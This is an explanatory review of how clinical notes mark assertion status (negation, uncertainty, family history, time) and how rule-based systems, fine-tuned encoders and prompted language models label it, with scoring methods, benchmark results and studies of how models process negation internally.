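# Assertion status in clinical text: how language models handle negation, uncertainty, family history and time

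## What assertion status is and how clinical notes mark it

Assertion status is the label for how a condition mentioned in a clinical note relates to the patient. The condition may be present, absent, possible, present only in certain circumstances, a future risk or in the past, or it may be someone else's. Each mention, meaning one occurrence of a condition, symptom or other medical concept, gets its own label, so the word "pneumonia" can appear three times in a note with three different labels. Doctors and nurses record many symptoms and conditions their patients do not have, because a symptom the patient denies narrows the diagnosis and a parent's illness changes the patient's risk. Human readers make these distinctions almost without noticing, but software needs rules or training to make them. Such software includes language models, the programs trained on large bodies of text that hospitals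 now use to search, summarise and draft notes.

Here is a short invented note:

> 58-year-old woman with 3 days of cough. Denies chest pain. Likely pneumonia on chest X-ray. PMH: pulmonary embolism 2015, treated and resolved. FH: mother, breast cancer at 52. Started on amoxicillin. Return if fever develops.

PMH stands for past medical history and FH for family history. The note contains six mentions of conditions, and only the cough is stated as a fact about the patient today. The other five each have a cue, which is a word, phrase, symbol or heading that signals assertion status.

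| Mention | Cue | Assertion status | Conclusion of a reader who ignored the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| cough | none | present | She has a cough (correct) |
| chest pain | "Denies" | absent | She has chest pain |
| pneumonia | "Likely" | possible | The diagnosis is certain |
| pulmonary embolism | "PMH", "2015", "resolved" | past | She has a blood clot in her lungs today |
| breast cancer | "FH", "mother" | someone else's | She has breast cancer |
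| fever | "Return if" | hypothetical | She has a fever |

Together, the mistakes also make this woman, who has a cough and probably a chest infection, look like an emergency patient with chest pain and a current pulmonary embolism.

### Six classes, one label per mention

Much of the research on assertion status uses six classes, or a variation on them, from a 2010 shared task, a contest in which every team runs its software on the same labelled documents. The US research centre i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) ran the task on discharge summaries and progress notes from hospitals in Boston and Pittsburgh. The software had to assign each medical problem in these documents to one of the six classes.

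The definitions below condense the instructions that *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gave to language models when it reused the task. The examples are sentences from the task's data, some shortened here, that *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) reprints. The shares are of the 18,550 mentions in the test documents and come from *Improving Classification of Medical Assertions in Clinical Notes* (Kim, Riloff and Meystre, 2011).

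| Class | Definition | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | The patient has the problem | "Overnight, the patient became hypoxic" | 70.2% |
| absent | The note asserts that the problem does not exist | "There was no evidence of diarrhea" | 19.5% |
| possible | The patient may have the problem, but the note expresses uncertainty | "Small stroke, nearly recovered, likely embolic from carotid artery" | 4.8% |
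| hypothetical | The patient may develop the problem | "one to two tablets every four hours p.r.n. pain" | 3.9% |
| conditional | The patient has the problem only under certain conditions | "He gets short of breath with one flight of stairs" | 0.9% |
| associated with someone else | The problem belongs to another person | "Mother suffer MI in her 50's" | 0.8% |

MI is a myocardial infarction, or heart attack. "P.r.n." means "as needed", so the prescriber is providing for pain that may or may not come. In the stroke sentence, "likely" applies only to the cause, a clot from the carotid artery. The stroke itself is not in doubt, so the label has to attach to a mention and not to a sentence.

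Conditional and hypothetical are easy to confuse. The man on the stairs does get short of breath, whereas the patient with the tablets may never feel the pain. The task's guidelines also class allergies as conditional, presumably because a reaction requires contact with the drug. The boundary is awkward enough that Kocaman and colleagues, who work for the software vendor John Snow Labs, left out the conditional class when they fine-tuned a language model (trained it further on labelled examples) for this task.

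The list has no class for past problems. *Determining Assertion Status for Medical Problems in Clinical Records*, by Clark, Aberdeen and colleagues, reports that the guidelines gave "his dyspnea resolved" (dyspnea is shortness of breath) as an example of an absent problem. By that rule, the invented patient's 2015 embolism gets the same label as the chest pain she has never had, although the difference matters to a doctor deciding whether to worry about a new clot. Partly for this reason, *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) adds a seventh class, "historical".

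A deeper limitation is that each mention gets only one label, even when two apply. The organisers handled such cases with an order of precedence, in which "associated with someone else" takes precedence over every other label. Clark and colleagues found a family history that read "no bleeds or strokes in other family members". Under the rules, "strokes" is labelled "associated with someone else", just as it would be if a relative had had one, so the label doesn't record the negation. Negation is also lost in an example from *A context-blocks model for identifying clinical relationships in patient records*, where a man denies chest pain, chest pressure, shortness of breath and dyspnea on exertion. The first three are labelled absent, but the last is labelled conditional because of "on exertion", even though he denied that too.

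### Separate axes for certainty, time and person

Assertion status can also be recorded as several separate values for each mention. *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) does this for emergency department reports, with values for negation (affirmed or negated), temporality (recent, historical or hypothetical) and experiencer, the person who has the condition (the patient or someone else). *Assertion Detection in Clinical Natural Language Processing using Large Language Models* (Ji, Yu and Wang, 2024) defines assertion status in much the same way but widens negation into certainty, which can be positive, negated, possible or hypothetical.

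Commercial software makes finer distinctions than the 2010 task, which had six labels. Microsoft's *Assertion detection*, the documentation for a text-analysis service, lists four axes. Certainty has five values, including separate ones for "probably yes", "probably no" and "could be either". Conditionality has three values, association (the experiencer) has two, and temporality has three. In theory, these allow 90 combinations.

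The difference shows in a sentence like "Father may have had a stroke in his forties", where the stroke is a relative's, in the past, and uncertain. Deléger, Campillos and colleagues (2017), in *Design of an extensive information representation scheme for clinical narratives*, reviewed the schemes that research groups had used to label notes. Two of these fall between the single label and the fully separate axes. A Mayo Clinic scheme had one slot for context (current, history of, family history of) and another for status (confirmed, possible, negated). The scheme for MiPACQ, a medical question-answering project, had a yes-or-no slot for negation and a second slot that held one of "possible", "history of" or "family history of".

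| Scheme | Labels for the father's stroke | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| i2b2/VA 2010 | associated with someone else | uncertainty, past |
| MiPACQ | not negated; family history of (or possible) | past, and either uncertainty or the father |
| Mayo Clinic | family history of; possible | past |
| Chapman and colleagues | affirmed; historical; other | uncertainty |
| Ji and colleagues | possible; past; family member | nothing |

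Terms describing a relative's illness often have a second qualifier, such as negation. *Next generation phenotyping using narrative reports* describes a data warehouse of rare-disease records in which 179,938 of the 701,947 family history terms, about one in four, were negated. A database that stored only "associated with someone else" would not distinguish relatives who had a disease from relatives who did not, and that distinction is most of the information for a geneticist.

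Separate axes also have drawbacks. A system has to get three or four answers right for each mention instead of one. Designers also disagree about which axis some categories belong on. Chapman and colleagues treat "hypothetical" as a kind of time, Ji and colleagues treat it as a degree of certainty, and Microsoft puts it on an axis with "conditional". Two studies that both report a score for "temporality" may therefore have measured different things. The 2007 axes also miss distinctions that the 2010 list captures. For example, they label breathlessness on the stairs as affirmed, recent and the patient's, without recording that it depends on exertion.

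Some mentions fit neither approach well. Apache cTAKES, an open-source program for reading clinical text, has an attribute for generic mentions, and its documentation gives the example "gave pt a diabetes brochure". That sentence can be true even if nobody in it has diabetes. Stinard gives another awkward case, a plan to consider a statin if the patient's lipids "remain elevated". The plan is hypothetical, but "remain" implies that the lipids are already high.

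### What carries the status in a note

Clinical notes mark assertion status mainly with cue words. Chapman and colleagues used 125 expressions for negation, including "no", "denies" and "without", and 12 for an experiencer other than the patient, such as "mother's". Hedges, which are cues that express uncertainty, include "likely", "suspected" and "cannot exclude". Each cue has a scope, the stretch of text it applies to, and the reader has to work out where it ends. In "She denies headache but complains of dizziness", "but" ends the scope of "denies". Some phrases look like negation cues but are not. For example, "gram negative" describes a type of bacterium, and "no increase" in a tumour does not mean the tumour is absent.

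A word or number can also indicate status without a separate cue. "Afebrile" means without fever, and "nontender" means that pressing on the area does not hurt. Chapman and colleagues' software treated "pulse rate 75" as a statement that the patient did not have tachycardia, a fast heartbeat.

Abbreviations pack the cue into two or three characters, and clinicians use them all the time:

- "r/o MI" usually means that the doctor wants to rule out a heart attack, so the heart attack is possible. "MI ruled out" means that the tests are back, and the heart attack is absent.
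- "h/o" stands for "history of". The word "history" is slippery, as Chapman and colleagues found, since it can refer to years (a history of chronic lung disease, which the patient will still have) or to the last few days.
- "s/p" stands for "status post", meaning after, as in "s/p appendectomy". Microsoft lists it with "ago" and "previously" as a hint that something belongs to the past.

Doctors may also use symbols, such as "+cough, -fever" for a cough without fever. The minus sign is easy to misread because a hyphen can also mark a list item, so "- fever" at the start of a line could either deny fever or list it as a complaint. A question mark before a diagnosis usually means the doctor suspects it, and Kim and colleagues found one before many of the "possible" mentions in the 2010 training documents.

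Section headings apply to everything beneath them, sometimes many lines away. On the 2010 test, the MITRE system correctly assigned 113 mentions to someone other than the patient, and 104 of them were in a family history section. It mistook 24 of the relatives' problems for the patient's own, and all of these were outside such sections, as in "Her brother had developed the typical rash". Hypothetical problems cluster under headings for discharge instructions and medication lists, and allergy headings point to the conditional class.

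Lists cause trouble because a cue may apply to one item or to all of them. Clark and colleagues describe a scan report that mentions a "question of pulmonary nodules", then fluid around the heart, then multiple liver metastases, all separated by commas. Their system applied "question of" to the metastases too and labelled them "possible". The reference label, which scorers treat as correct, was "present". In the patient's denial of chest pain and three other symptoms, by contrast, the cue applies to the whole list. Both sentences separate their items with commas, so it takes some medical knowledge to tell how far each cue applies.

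Finally, clinicians can convey status without adding any cue. "3 days of cough" implies that the cough is real, current and the patient's. Software designers build in the same convention. Chapman and colleagues' software sets every mention to affirmed, recent and patient by default, and changes a value only when it finds a cue. Microsoft's service returns a label only when it differs from the default. The convention is sensible, but it skews errors toward the default. If the software misses a cue, the result looks like any ordinary finding. In 70% of the MITRE system's errors in 2010, the system labeled a mention "present" that belonged to another class.

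Assertion status applies only to conditions that a note mentions. If a note never mentions diabetes, there is nothing to label, and a reader cannot conclude that anyone checked for it.

### How researchers score a system

The simplest measure of a system is accuracy, the share of mentions where its label matches the reference label. Accuracy can make a system look much better than it is, because some assertion classes are much larger than others. For example, *A Framework for Flexible Extraction of Clinical Event Contextual Properties* (Agarwal, Searle and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of model on labelled mentions from 14 projects at Guy's and St Thomas', a hospital trust in London. On its presence axis, 7,430 of the 8,986 mentions are labelled present, 978 hypothetical and 578 not present.

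Suppose a program ignores the text and always answers "present". It is right 7,430 times out of 8,986, an accuracy of 83%. Three further measures, calculated for one class at a time, reveal the problem:

- Precision is the share of the program's labels for a class that are right. For "present" it is 7,430 / 8,986, or 0.83.
- Recall is the share of the true cases that the program finds. For "present" it is 1.00, since the program finds them all.
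- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For "present" that comes to 0.91.

The program never assigns the other two labels, so recall for those classes is zero and precision is undefined. By convention, their F1 is also zero.

Two common averages turn these into a single score. A macro average gives each class equal weight, which here gives (0.91 + 0 + 0) / 3, or about 0.30. A micro average is calculated from all the mentions pooled together. When every mention gets exactly one label, each mistake counts once as a false alarm for the class chosen and once as a miss for the right class, so micro precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy, which is 0.83 for this useless program.

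A better program might recognise 400 of the 578 not-present mentions but wrongly give that label to 100 present ones, while still labelling every hypothetical mention present. For "not present", its precision is 400 / 500, or 0.80, its recall is 400 / 578, or 0.69, and its F1 is 0.74. Accuracy rises only from 83% to 86%, but macro F1 rises from 0.30 to 0.55, which is closer to how a doctor would judge the improvement.

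Real systems show the same gap. Kim and colleagues' entry in the 2010 contest had a micro F1 of 93.0 out of 100 and a macro F1 of 76.4. It found only 22% of the conditional problems, but these make up less than 1% of the test mentions, so even missing all of them would lower micro F1 by less than a point.

The balance of the classes depends on the notes and on which conditions people choose to label. In the 90 emergency department reports that Chapman and colleagues used to test their program, 773 of the 1,620 mentions were negated, nearly half. Only 8 belonged to someone other than the patient, and the program found 4 of them, a recall of 50%. Eight cases are too few to tell whether the program is quite good or very poor at finding such mentions.

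The London dataset has the same weakness on its experiencer axis. Only 75 of its 8,985 experiencer labels are "family"; another 1,002 are "other", and the rest are "patient". Agarwal and colleagues tried to collect more examples of the rare classes, but the proportions did not change. A program that assigned all 75 relatives' conditions to the patient would lose 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. But in one of its projects, the trust looks for patients' relatives who served in the armed forces, and that project depends on the "family" label. If researchers set aside a fifth of the data for testing, they would have 15 family mentions, and each one would change recall by almost seven percentage points.

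## How rules, trained classifiers and prompted models assign a label

In the most direct test of assertion status, a system receives a sentence with one mention marked and assigns that mention a label. The system doesn't have to find the mention or reconcile it with the rest of the chart. Researchers have tried hand-written rules, classifiers trained on labelled examples, and general language models prompted with written instructions. The newer methods have not fully replaced the rules, which need little computing power and are easy to inspect.

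### Rules: NegEx and ConText

NegEx, a program that Wendy Chapman and colleagues published in 2001, uses lists of phrases to detect whether a note negates a condition, without analyzing grammar. ConText, which Harkema and colleagues described most fully in 2009, extends the method to experiencer and temporality.

Here is an invented sentence that mentions fever, cough, sputum and pneumonia:

> Denies fever but has cough, no increase in sputum; pneumonia was ruled out.

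A program of this type labels the four mentions as follows:

1. Set every mention to the default, which is present.
2. Discard false cues. "No increase" is on a list of them, so the program ignores the "no" in it.
3. Find the real cues, here "denies" and "ruled out".
4. Look up the direction of each cue. "Denies" applies to the words after it, and "ruled out" to the words before it.
5. Find where each scope ends. Going forward from "denies", the program stops at "but". Going backward from "ruled out", it stops at the semicolon.
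6. Change the mentions inside a scope to absent. Fever and pneumonia become absent, while cough and sputum stay present.

If the scope of "denies" did not end at "but", it would include the cough, and the program would mark the patient's main symptom as absent. ConText repeats the search with other lists of trigger terms, so "mother" changes the experiencer and "history of" changes the temporality.

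Versions differ in what ends a scope. The original NegEx let a cue reach about five words, whereas ConText usually lets it run to the end of the sentence unless a terminating word comes first. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) still uses rules in this style, and semicolons, contrast words and intervening assertions can all end a scope. Within a sentence, negation overrides uncertainty, but across sentences an affirmation overrides uncertainty, which overrides negation. A report that rules out pneumonia in one sentence and calls it possible in another is therefore labeled uncertain. The project uses these labels to train and score other systems, so any mistake in the rules can affect both training and scoring.

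It is easy to write a sentence that defeats the method:

> Denies that the chest pain has eased.

A rule-based program can mislabel the pain in "She denies that the chest pain has resolved." The pain falls within the scope of "denies," and no word between them ends that scope, so the program labels the pain absent even though the patient still has it. A programmer could add "denies that" to the list of false cues, but the program would then label the pain present in "She denies that she has chest pain." The two sentences differ in grammar, which a list of phrases doesn't capture.

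Distance between a finding and its cue also causes errors. In "His rash on the right hand was examined further and is now resolved", ten words separate "rash" from "resolved", so a rule with a five-word limit misses the connection. A scope that covers the whole sentence catches it, but would also wrongly negate the arthritis in "No fracture, moderate arthritis of the hip".

Stinard quotes a recall of 77.8% for the original NegEx, which means it missed more than one in five negated conditions. Stinard's own rule-based classifier, from 2026, extends NegEx and ConText to seven classes with 122 patterns. On a sample of 189 mentions, its F1 was 0.970 for negation but 0.667 for "possible". It found all 15 possible mentions, but half of the mentions it labeled possible belonged to other classes. This usually happened when "likely" or "concerning for" appeared near a condition that physicians judged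 to be present.

Stinard sampled mentions according to the labels the classifier had predicted. This provides enough rare cases to score, but it inflates recall. In a full set of notes, most of the cases a classifier misses are among the many mentions it labels present, and the sample included few of those mentions.

### Fine-tuned encoders

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an encoder, a language model that turns text into numbers representing each word in its context rather than writing replies. Van Aken, Trajanovska and colleagues (2021) adapted it to assertion status in *Assertion Detection in Clinical Notes* by putting a marker on each side of the mention and giving the model the whole sentence. A final layer converts the model's output into a probability for each class. During training, the software compares those probabilities with the reference label and adjusts the model's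 weights to make that label more probable. The model learns from examples, without a handwritten list of cues, that "denies" before a marked mention usually goes with "absent".

Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models, hosts the resulting model with a worked example. In the sentence "The patient recovered during the night and now denies any shortness of breath", the model labels the marked phrase "shortness of breath" as "absent" with a score of 0.98. This score is the probability the model assigns to the label, and it may differ from the share of such answers that are correct.

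Van Aken and colleagues trained and tested models on the 2010 i2b2/VA notes, keeping only the present, possible and absent classes. Their best model was a BERT further trained on biomedical papers and discharge summaries. They then tested it on notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, without training it on the labels for those notes. The table gives F1 for each class. The support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, comes from the 2010 contest.

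| Model | Test notes | Present | Possible | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | i2b2 | 0.959 | 0.643 | 0.939 |
| BERT, general text only | i2b2 | 0.968 | 0.704 | 0.943 |
| BERT, discharge summaries | i2b2 | 0.979 | 0.786 | 0.972 |
| Same model | MIMIC-III discharge summaries | 0.951 | 0.663 | 0.939 |
| Same model | MIMIC-III physician letters | 0.929 | 0.593 | 0.892 |
| Same model | MIMIC-III nurse letters | 0.967 | 0.710 | 0.900 |
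| Same model | MIMIC-III radiology reports | 0.950 | 0.691 | 0.977 |

Most of the gain over the older classifier came on "possible", and much of that gain disappeared on the new notes. Some of these scores are based on very few cases, since the nurse letters contain only 14 "possible" mentions and the physician letters 34. Still, "possible" has the lowest score in every row, including the discharge summaries, which contain 250 such mentions.

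Van Aken and colleagues also examined the best model's errors and traced about 45% to inconsistent reference labels, which came from mistakes or disagreements between annotators. Phrases such as "concerning for" and "consistent with" were labeled "present" in some places and "possible" in others, so no model can get all of them right. About 20% of the errors, including the one in the rash sentence above, involved a cue far from the mention. This is a little surprising, since BERT can in principle connect any two words in a sentence. The researchers suspect that it had learned to use only nearby cues. Lists accounted for another 8% of the errors and misspellings, such as "probalbe", for 5%.

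An encoder also cannot use information outside the text it receives. If a note lists "breast cancer at 52" under the heading "Family History" and the model receives only that line, nothing in its input shows that the cancer was a relative's.

### Early tests of prompted models

With a general language model, the user describes the labels in a prompt and supplies the text. No training is necessary, though a few worked examples often help. In 2024, Ji and colleagues used ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, to compare a plain question with more elaborate methods. Chain-of-thought prompting leads the model through intermediate questions, such as whether "persistent" migraines are affecting the patient now. Self-consistency collects several answers and keeps the most frequent one. Tree-of-thought prompting explores several lines of reasoning and picks the one that scores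 best.

They also fine-tuned Llama 2 with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps a model's original weight matrix W fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the model uses W + BA. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, for example, a rank-8 version trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Each training session took an hour on one graphics processor.

The approach reached a micro F1 of 0.89 on i2b2 notes but only 0.74 on local notes about snoring and sleep apnoea. The scores by class for the fine-tuned Llama 2 were much more uneven:

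| Class | F1 on i2b2 | F1 on sleep notes | Mentions in the sleep test |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | 0.99 | 0.92 | 28 |
| absent | 0.98 | 0.14 | 15 |
| possible | 0.96 | 0.36 | 9 |
| hypothetical | 0.88 | 0.88 | 9 |
| family | 0.67 | 0.53 | 12 |
| historical | not tested | 0.76 | 19 |

The drop from 0.98 to 0.14 on negation is surprising because negation is the easiest of the minority classes in most studies. The small test set, with only 92 mentions, may partly explain it, as may the training data, which had ten times as many i2b2 mentions as sleep mentions. But four of the six sleep scores for the fine-tuned model, including the 0.14, are identical to those of the same model with a plain prompt and no fine-tuning. Either the training had no effect on those classes or there was an error in the reporting.

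Ji and colleagues also report a puzzling baseline, an F1 of zero for BERT on "possible" in i2b2 notes. They cite the 2021 work by van Aken and colleagues, in which every BERT model tested scored at least 0.70 on that class. A difference in how the two groups set up the model or mapped its labels seems more likely than a complete failure. The fall from 0.89 to 0.74 is still a reasonable warning about moving a system to new notes, but the scores for individual classes are weak evidence.

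In one note, a language model labelled joint stiffness present, although a later sentence said that the patient's earlier symptoms "are no longer present" without naming the stiffness. In another, a list of complaints included snoring and daytime sleepiness, and the model labelled sleep apnoea present, although nobody had diagnosed it. NegEx would not make the second mistake, because it only labels conditions that appear in the text. A language model can use medical knowledge to guess a diagnosis, and here it labelled its guess as if the note had stated it.

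### Comparisons from 2025

Agarwal and colleagues compared a fine-tuned BERT with two prompted models on their London hospital notes. The prompted models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, received nine worked examples for each task, three per class. The table shows recall for each class.

| Class | Mentions in the dataset | BERT, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | Mistral 7B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
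| present | 7,430 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| hypothetical | 978 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| not present | 578 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| patient | 7,908 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| other person | 1,002 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| family | 75 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| recent | 7,771 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| past | 733 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| future | 484 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

Llama's accuracy on presence was 84%, one percentage point higher than always answering "present" would achieve. On the other two axes, both prompted models did worse than always choosing the most common label. For example, always answering "patient" would be right 88% of the time, compared with 69% for Llama and 74% for Mistral.

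BERT was clearly better on the rare classes, but its recall on "present" was 0.90. At that rate, it would mislabel about 740 conditions that patients have across the whole dataset, which is more than the total number of not-present mentions. Llama would mislabel about 220. A hospital that mainly wants a complete list of current diagnoses might care more about these errors than about the rare classes.

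The comparison also favoured BERT, which was trained on labelled notes from the same hospital trust, while the prompted models saw nine examples. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning the larger models would have been fairer, but say that their clinical sites lack the computing power to do so. A typical project there labels tens of thousands of mentions, and a run over decades of records would involve millions, so cost is a major reason hospitals still use small models.

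Kocaman and colleagues compared larger models in 2025. Their fine-tuned language model had an accuracy of 0.962 and OpenAI's GPT-4o had 0.901, or roughly 38 and 99 errors per thousand mentions. The widest gap they report for any class was on hypothetical conditions, but this may not be the gap with GPT-4o, because the study has several competitors. Its tables show which one each gap refers to.

Their employer, John Snow Labs, sells the winning system and has offered such models for years. The company's *Detect Assertion Status (assertion_dl_biobert_scope_L10R10)* (2022), a catalogue entry for an earlier model, describes licensed software trained on an expanded version of the 2010 i2b2/VA data. The result could still be right despite the commercial interest, since training on a task's own labels should give some advantage. But vendors choose the competitors and the prompts, so an independent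 repeat would be more useful than a more precise score.

BRIDGE, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues built in 2025 to test 95 language models on clinical text, includes a harder form of the i2b2 assertion task. The model receives a whole discharge summary or progress note and must list every medical problem in it and assign each to one of the six classes. It loses credit for any problem it overlooks, even one it would have labelled correctly. The benchmark therefore groups the task under named entity recognition, which means finding and classifying terms in a text. The best average score for that group without examples was 49.4 out of 100, by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The group also includes tasks such as finding drug names and removing patients' names, in several languages, so the score reflects the difficulty of extraction in general. It doesn't measure how well Gemini handles negation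 and can't be compared with GPT-4o's 0.901.

All of these language models date from 2025 or earlier, and the ones that did worst, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, were small even then. The London results in particular are weak evidence of how the best models of December 2026 would handle the same notes.

### Rarity, ambiguity and label definitions

Different systems are weak on different classes. Rules and encoders both do poorly on "possible". The prompted models in the London study did worst on hypothetical conditions, past conditions and conditions of people other than the patient. Scores for "absent" are usually high, except for the small models and in the sleep results, which are doubtful.

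Trained models do poorly on some classes partly because those classes are rare. When Agarwal and colleagues trained BERT with errors on rare classes weighted more heavily, its recall was 81% for family mentions and 77% for hypothetical mentions. They then added synthetic examples written by Mistral 7B and trained on a balanced subset of the data before moving on to all of it. Recall rose to 94% for family mentions and 84% for hypothetical mentions.

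But rarity doesn't fully explain how well a model finds a class. "Family" is by far the rarest class in the London data, yet BERT found a larger share of it than of any other minority class. The researchers attribute this to the clear boundaries between the experiencer classes. A word like "mother" or "sibling" is enough to identify most cases, whereas the past and future classes cover very different lengths of time, often without a date.

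Rarity is an even weaker explanation for the prompted models, which were given nine examples with the classes in equal numbers and so had no way to learn how common each class was in London. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that these models choose the default label unless a cue is explicit. That fits the presence results, where Llama found 97% of present mentions and 3% of hypothetical ones, but not the experiencer results, where it attributed about a quarter of the patients' own conditions to someone else.

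The prompt's wording may be a better explanation there. The class "other" covers people who are neither the patient nor a relative, such as members of a support group for multiple sclerosis. It appears in the printed prompt as "not applicable", with no explanation that it refers to other people. A careful human with only those instructions might also have got most of the cases wrong.

"Hypothetical" has a similar problem. The i2b2 class concerns the patient's own future, whereas one of the London examples is a general remark that patients with severe kidney damage might need dialysis. The i2b2 class also follows its own conventions. For example, pain in an as-needed prescription is labeled "hypothetical", though a sensible reader could conclude that the patient has pain. A fine-tuned model learns this convention from its training examples, but a general model has to be given it in the prompt.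 This may be why Kocaman and colleagues saw their widest gap on that class, although their accuracy figures alone can't confirm it.

BRIDGE offers some indirect support. Adding five randomly chosen examples improved the overall scores of 91 of the 95 models, with large gains on extraction tasks. Wu and colleagues think the examples clarified the definitions and criteria. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only 11 models, and only slightly. If the models had mainly been failing to reason, it would probably have helped more than the examples did.

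The "possible" label is hard to assign mainly because the phrases that signal it are ambiguous. Doctors use "consistent with" both for a diagnosis they have accepted and for one they are still considering, and annotators have to choose between the two readings. Stinard's rules and the 2021 BERT model both had trouble with this kind of phrase, although they work in completely different ways. More examples would help only if annotators agreed on what the phrase meant.

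Both rarity and definition could affect results for "conditional", but there is too little evidence to choose between these explanations. Kocaman and colleagues, van Aken and colleagues, and Ji and colleagues all left the class out.

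## Negated conditions

In the 2010 i2b2/VA data, "absent" is the second most common label, after "present", and trained classifiers usually assign it well. But general language models still get some very simple negated questions wrong. In 2026, two research groups studied the models' internal workings to find out why. Neither group tested clinical notes, but their results suggest where models might have trouble with negation in them.

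### What happens inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. It represents each token in its context as a long list of numbers. In each layer, attention heads update these numbers by copying information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a head can carry "not" to the word it negates. Feed-forward networks then update each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would continue the text. The difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities, so a token whose logit is 2 points higher than another's is e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

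Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open models on 648 pairs of prompts (162 questions, each in four wordings). The prompts in each pair differ only by a negation, such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". For each pair they chose two answers, one correct for each prompt, and checked which had the higher logit. All six models scored above 90% on the positive prompts but only between 45% and 58% on the negated ones, where guessing would give 50%. A typical mistake was to complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird".

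Accuracy only records which answer came out ahead. The researchers also wanted to know whether the negation had moved the logits at all, so they defined a second measure, sensitivity. Let P+ be the positive prompt and P− the negated one, with correct answers y+ and y−. The logit difference between any two answers a and b after a prompt P is

> Δ(P; a, b) = ℓ_P(a) − ℓ_P(b)

where ℓ_P(a) is the logit of answer a. Sensitivity is the share of pairs for which

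> Δ(P−; y−, y+) > Δ(P+; y−, y+)

In an example with invented numbers, the logit after "can fly" is 9 for "bird" and 3 for "dog", so the difference ("dog" minus "bird") is −6. After "cannot fly", the logits are 7 and 5, so the difference is −2. The pair counts as sensitive because the difference rose, but the answer is still wrong because "bird" still has the higher logit.

| Model | Accuracy, positive prompts | Accuracy, negated prompts | Sensitivity | Accuracy, negated prompts, late attention disabled |
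|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

Sensitivity is a weak test because it counts a tiny shift as much as a decisive one. Still, a model that ignored the "not" would be unlikely to shift in the right direction more than 95% of the time.

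The last column comes from an experiment to find out what was overriding the shift. Zhou and colleagues disabled all the attention heads from a chosen layer upward by letting each token attend only to itself and to the first token of the prompt, which carries no content. This stopped the late heads from bringing in information from the rest of the sentence. Accuracy on negated prompts rose in every model. In Llama-3.1 it went from 50.5% to 67.8%, which still left about a third of the answers wrong. The late heads had apparently been promoting the answer that usually goes with the key word, such as "bird" with "fly", after earlier layers had dealt with the negation. The gain is somewhat inflated because the researchers tried every layer as the starting point and reported the best result.

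Snapshots of OLMo-2 from different stages of its training suggest that scores near 50% were not the result of simple guessing. Its accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early in training, then recovered and levelled off, whereas guessing would have kept it near 50% throughout. The model seems to have learned early on to favour the associated answer.

The researchers also traced negation through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. By layer 4, the model's representation of the negated word already included the negation. Around layer 14, attention heads passed on something like the opposite concept, such as "solid" for "not gas" or "inland" for "not located near the ocean". Around layer 17, other heads shifted the model back toward the usual answer. To check the middle step on a larger scale, the researchers had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, read the words that the middle layers promoted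 most strongly. It found a word related to the negated phrase in more than 80% of the examples. Words for the original concept were among the most strongly suppressed in only about 30%. On this evidence, the model mainly builds an alternative concept and only weakly suppresses the negated one.

### Repeated answers in newer models

The models in that study are small, and some were two or three years old by 2026. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, included two newer commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, although neither is among the strongest models of December 2026. They took questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" from six datasets and negated them with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", which gave 105,048 pairs. When a model answered the original question correctly, they checked whether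 it gave the same answer to the negated one. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an easy question, since any city except Madrid is a correct answer.

The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52.0% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 39.7%. These averages include two sets of questions about images. On the four text sets alone, the rates are 57.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 45.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.

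People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so some of these repeats may occur because a model trained to be helpful treats the "not" as a slip and answers the question the user probably meant. The scoring still counts these answers as failures. In clinical notes, a "no" that looks like a typing error is much rarer than one the writer intended.

In the six open models, repetition was more common when the model had been more confident in its original answer. This is the reverse of what one would expect from a person, since anyone who is sure that Madrid is the capital also knows exactly which city to leave out. Yoon and colleagues traced the reason mainly in Google's Gemma 3 12B. When that model handles a negated question correctly, three things change:

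- Attention heads that retrieve the original answer weaken.
- Other heads strengthen the general kind of answer the question calls for, here a city.
- Neurons in the feed-forward networks promote a favourite of that kind, such as "Paris", often the same one whatever the original answer was.

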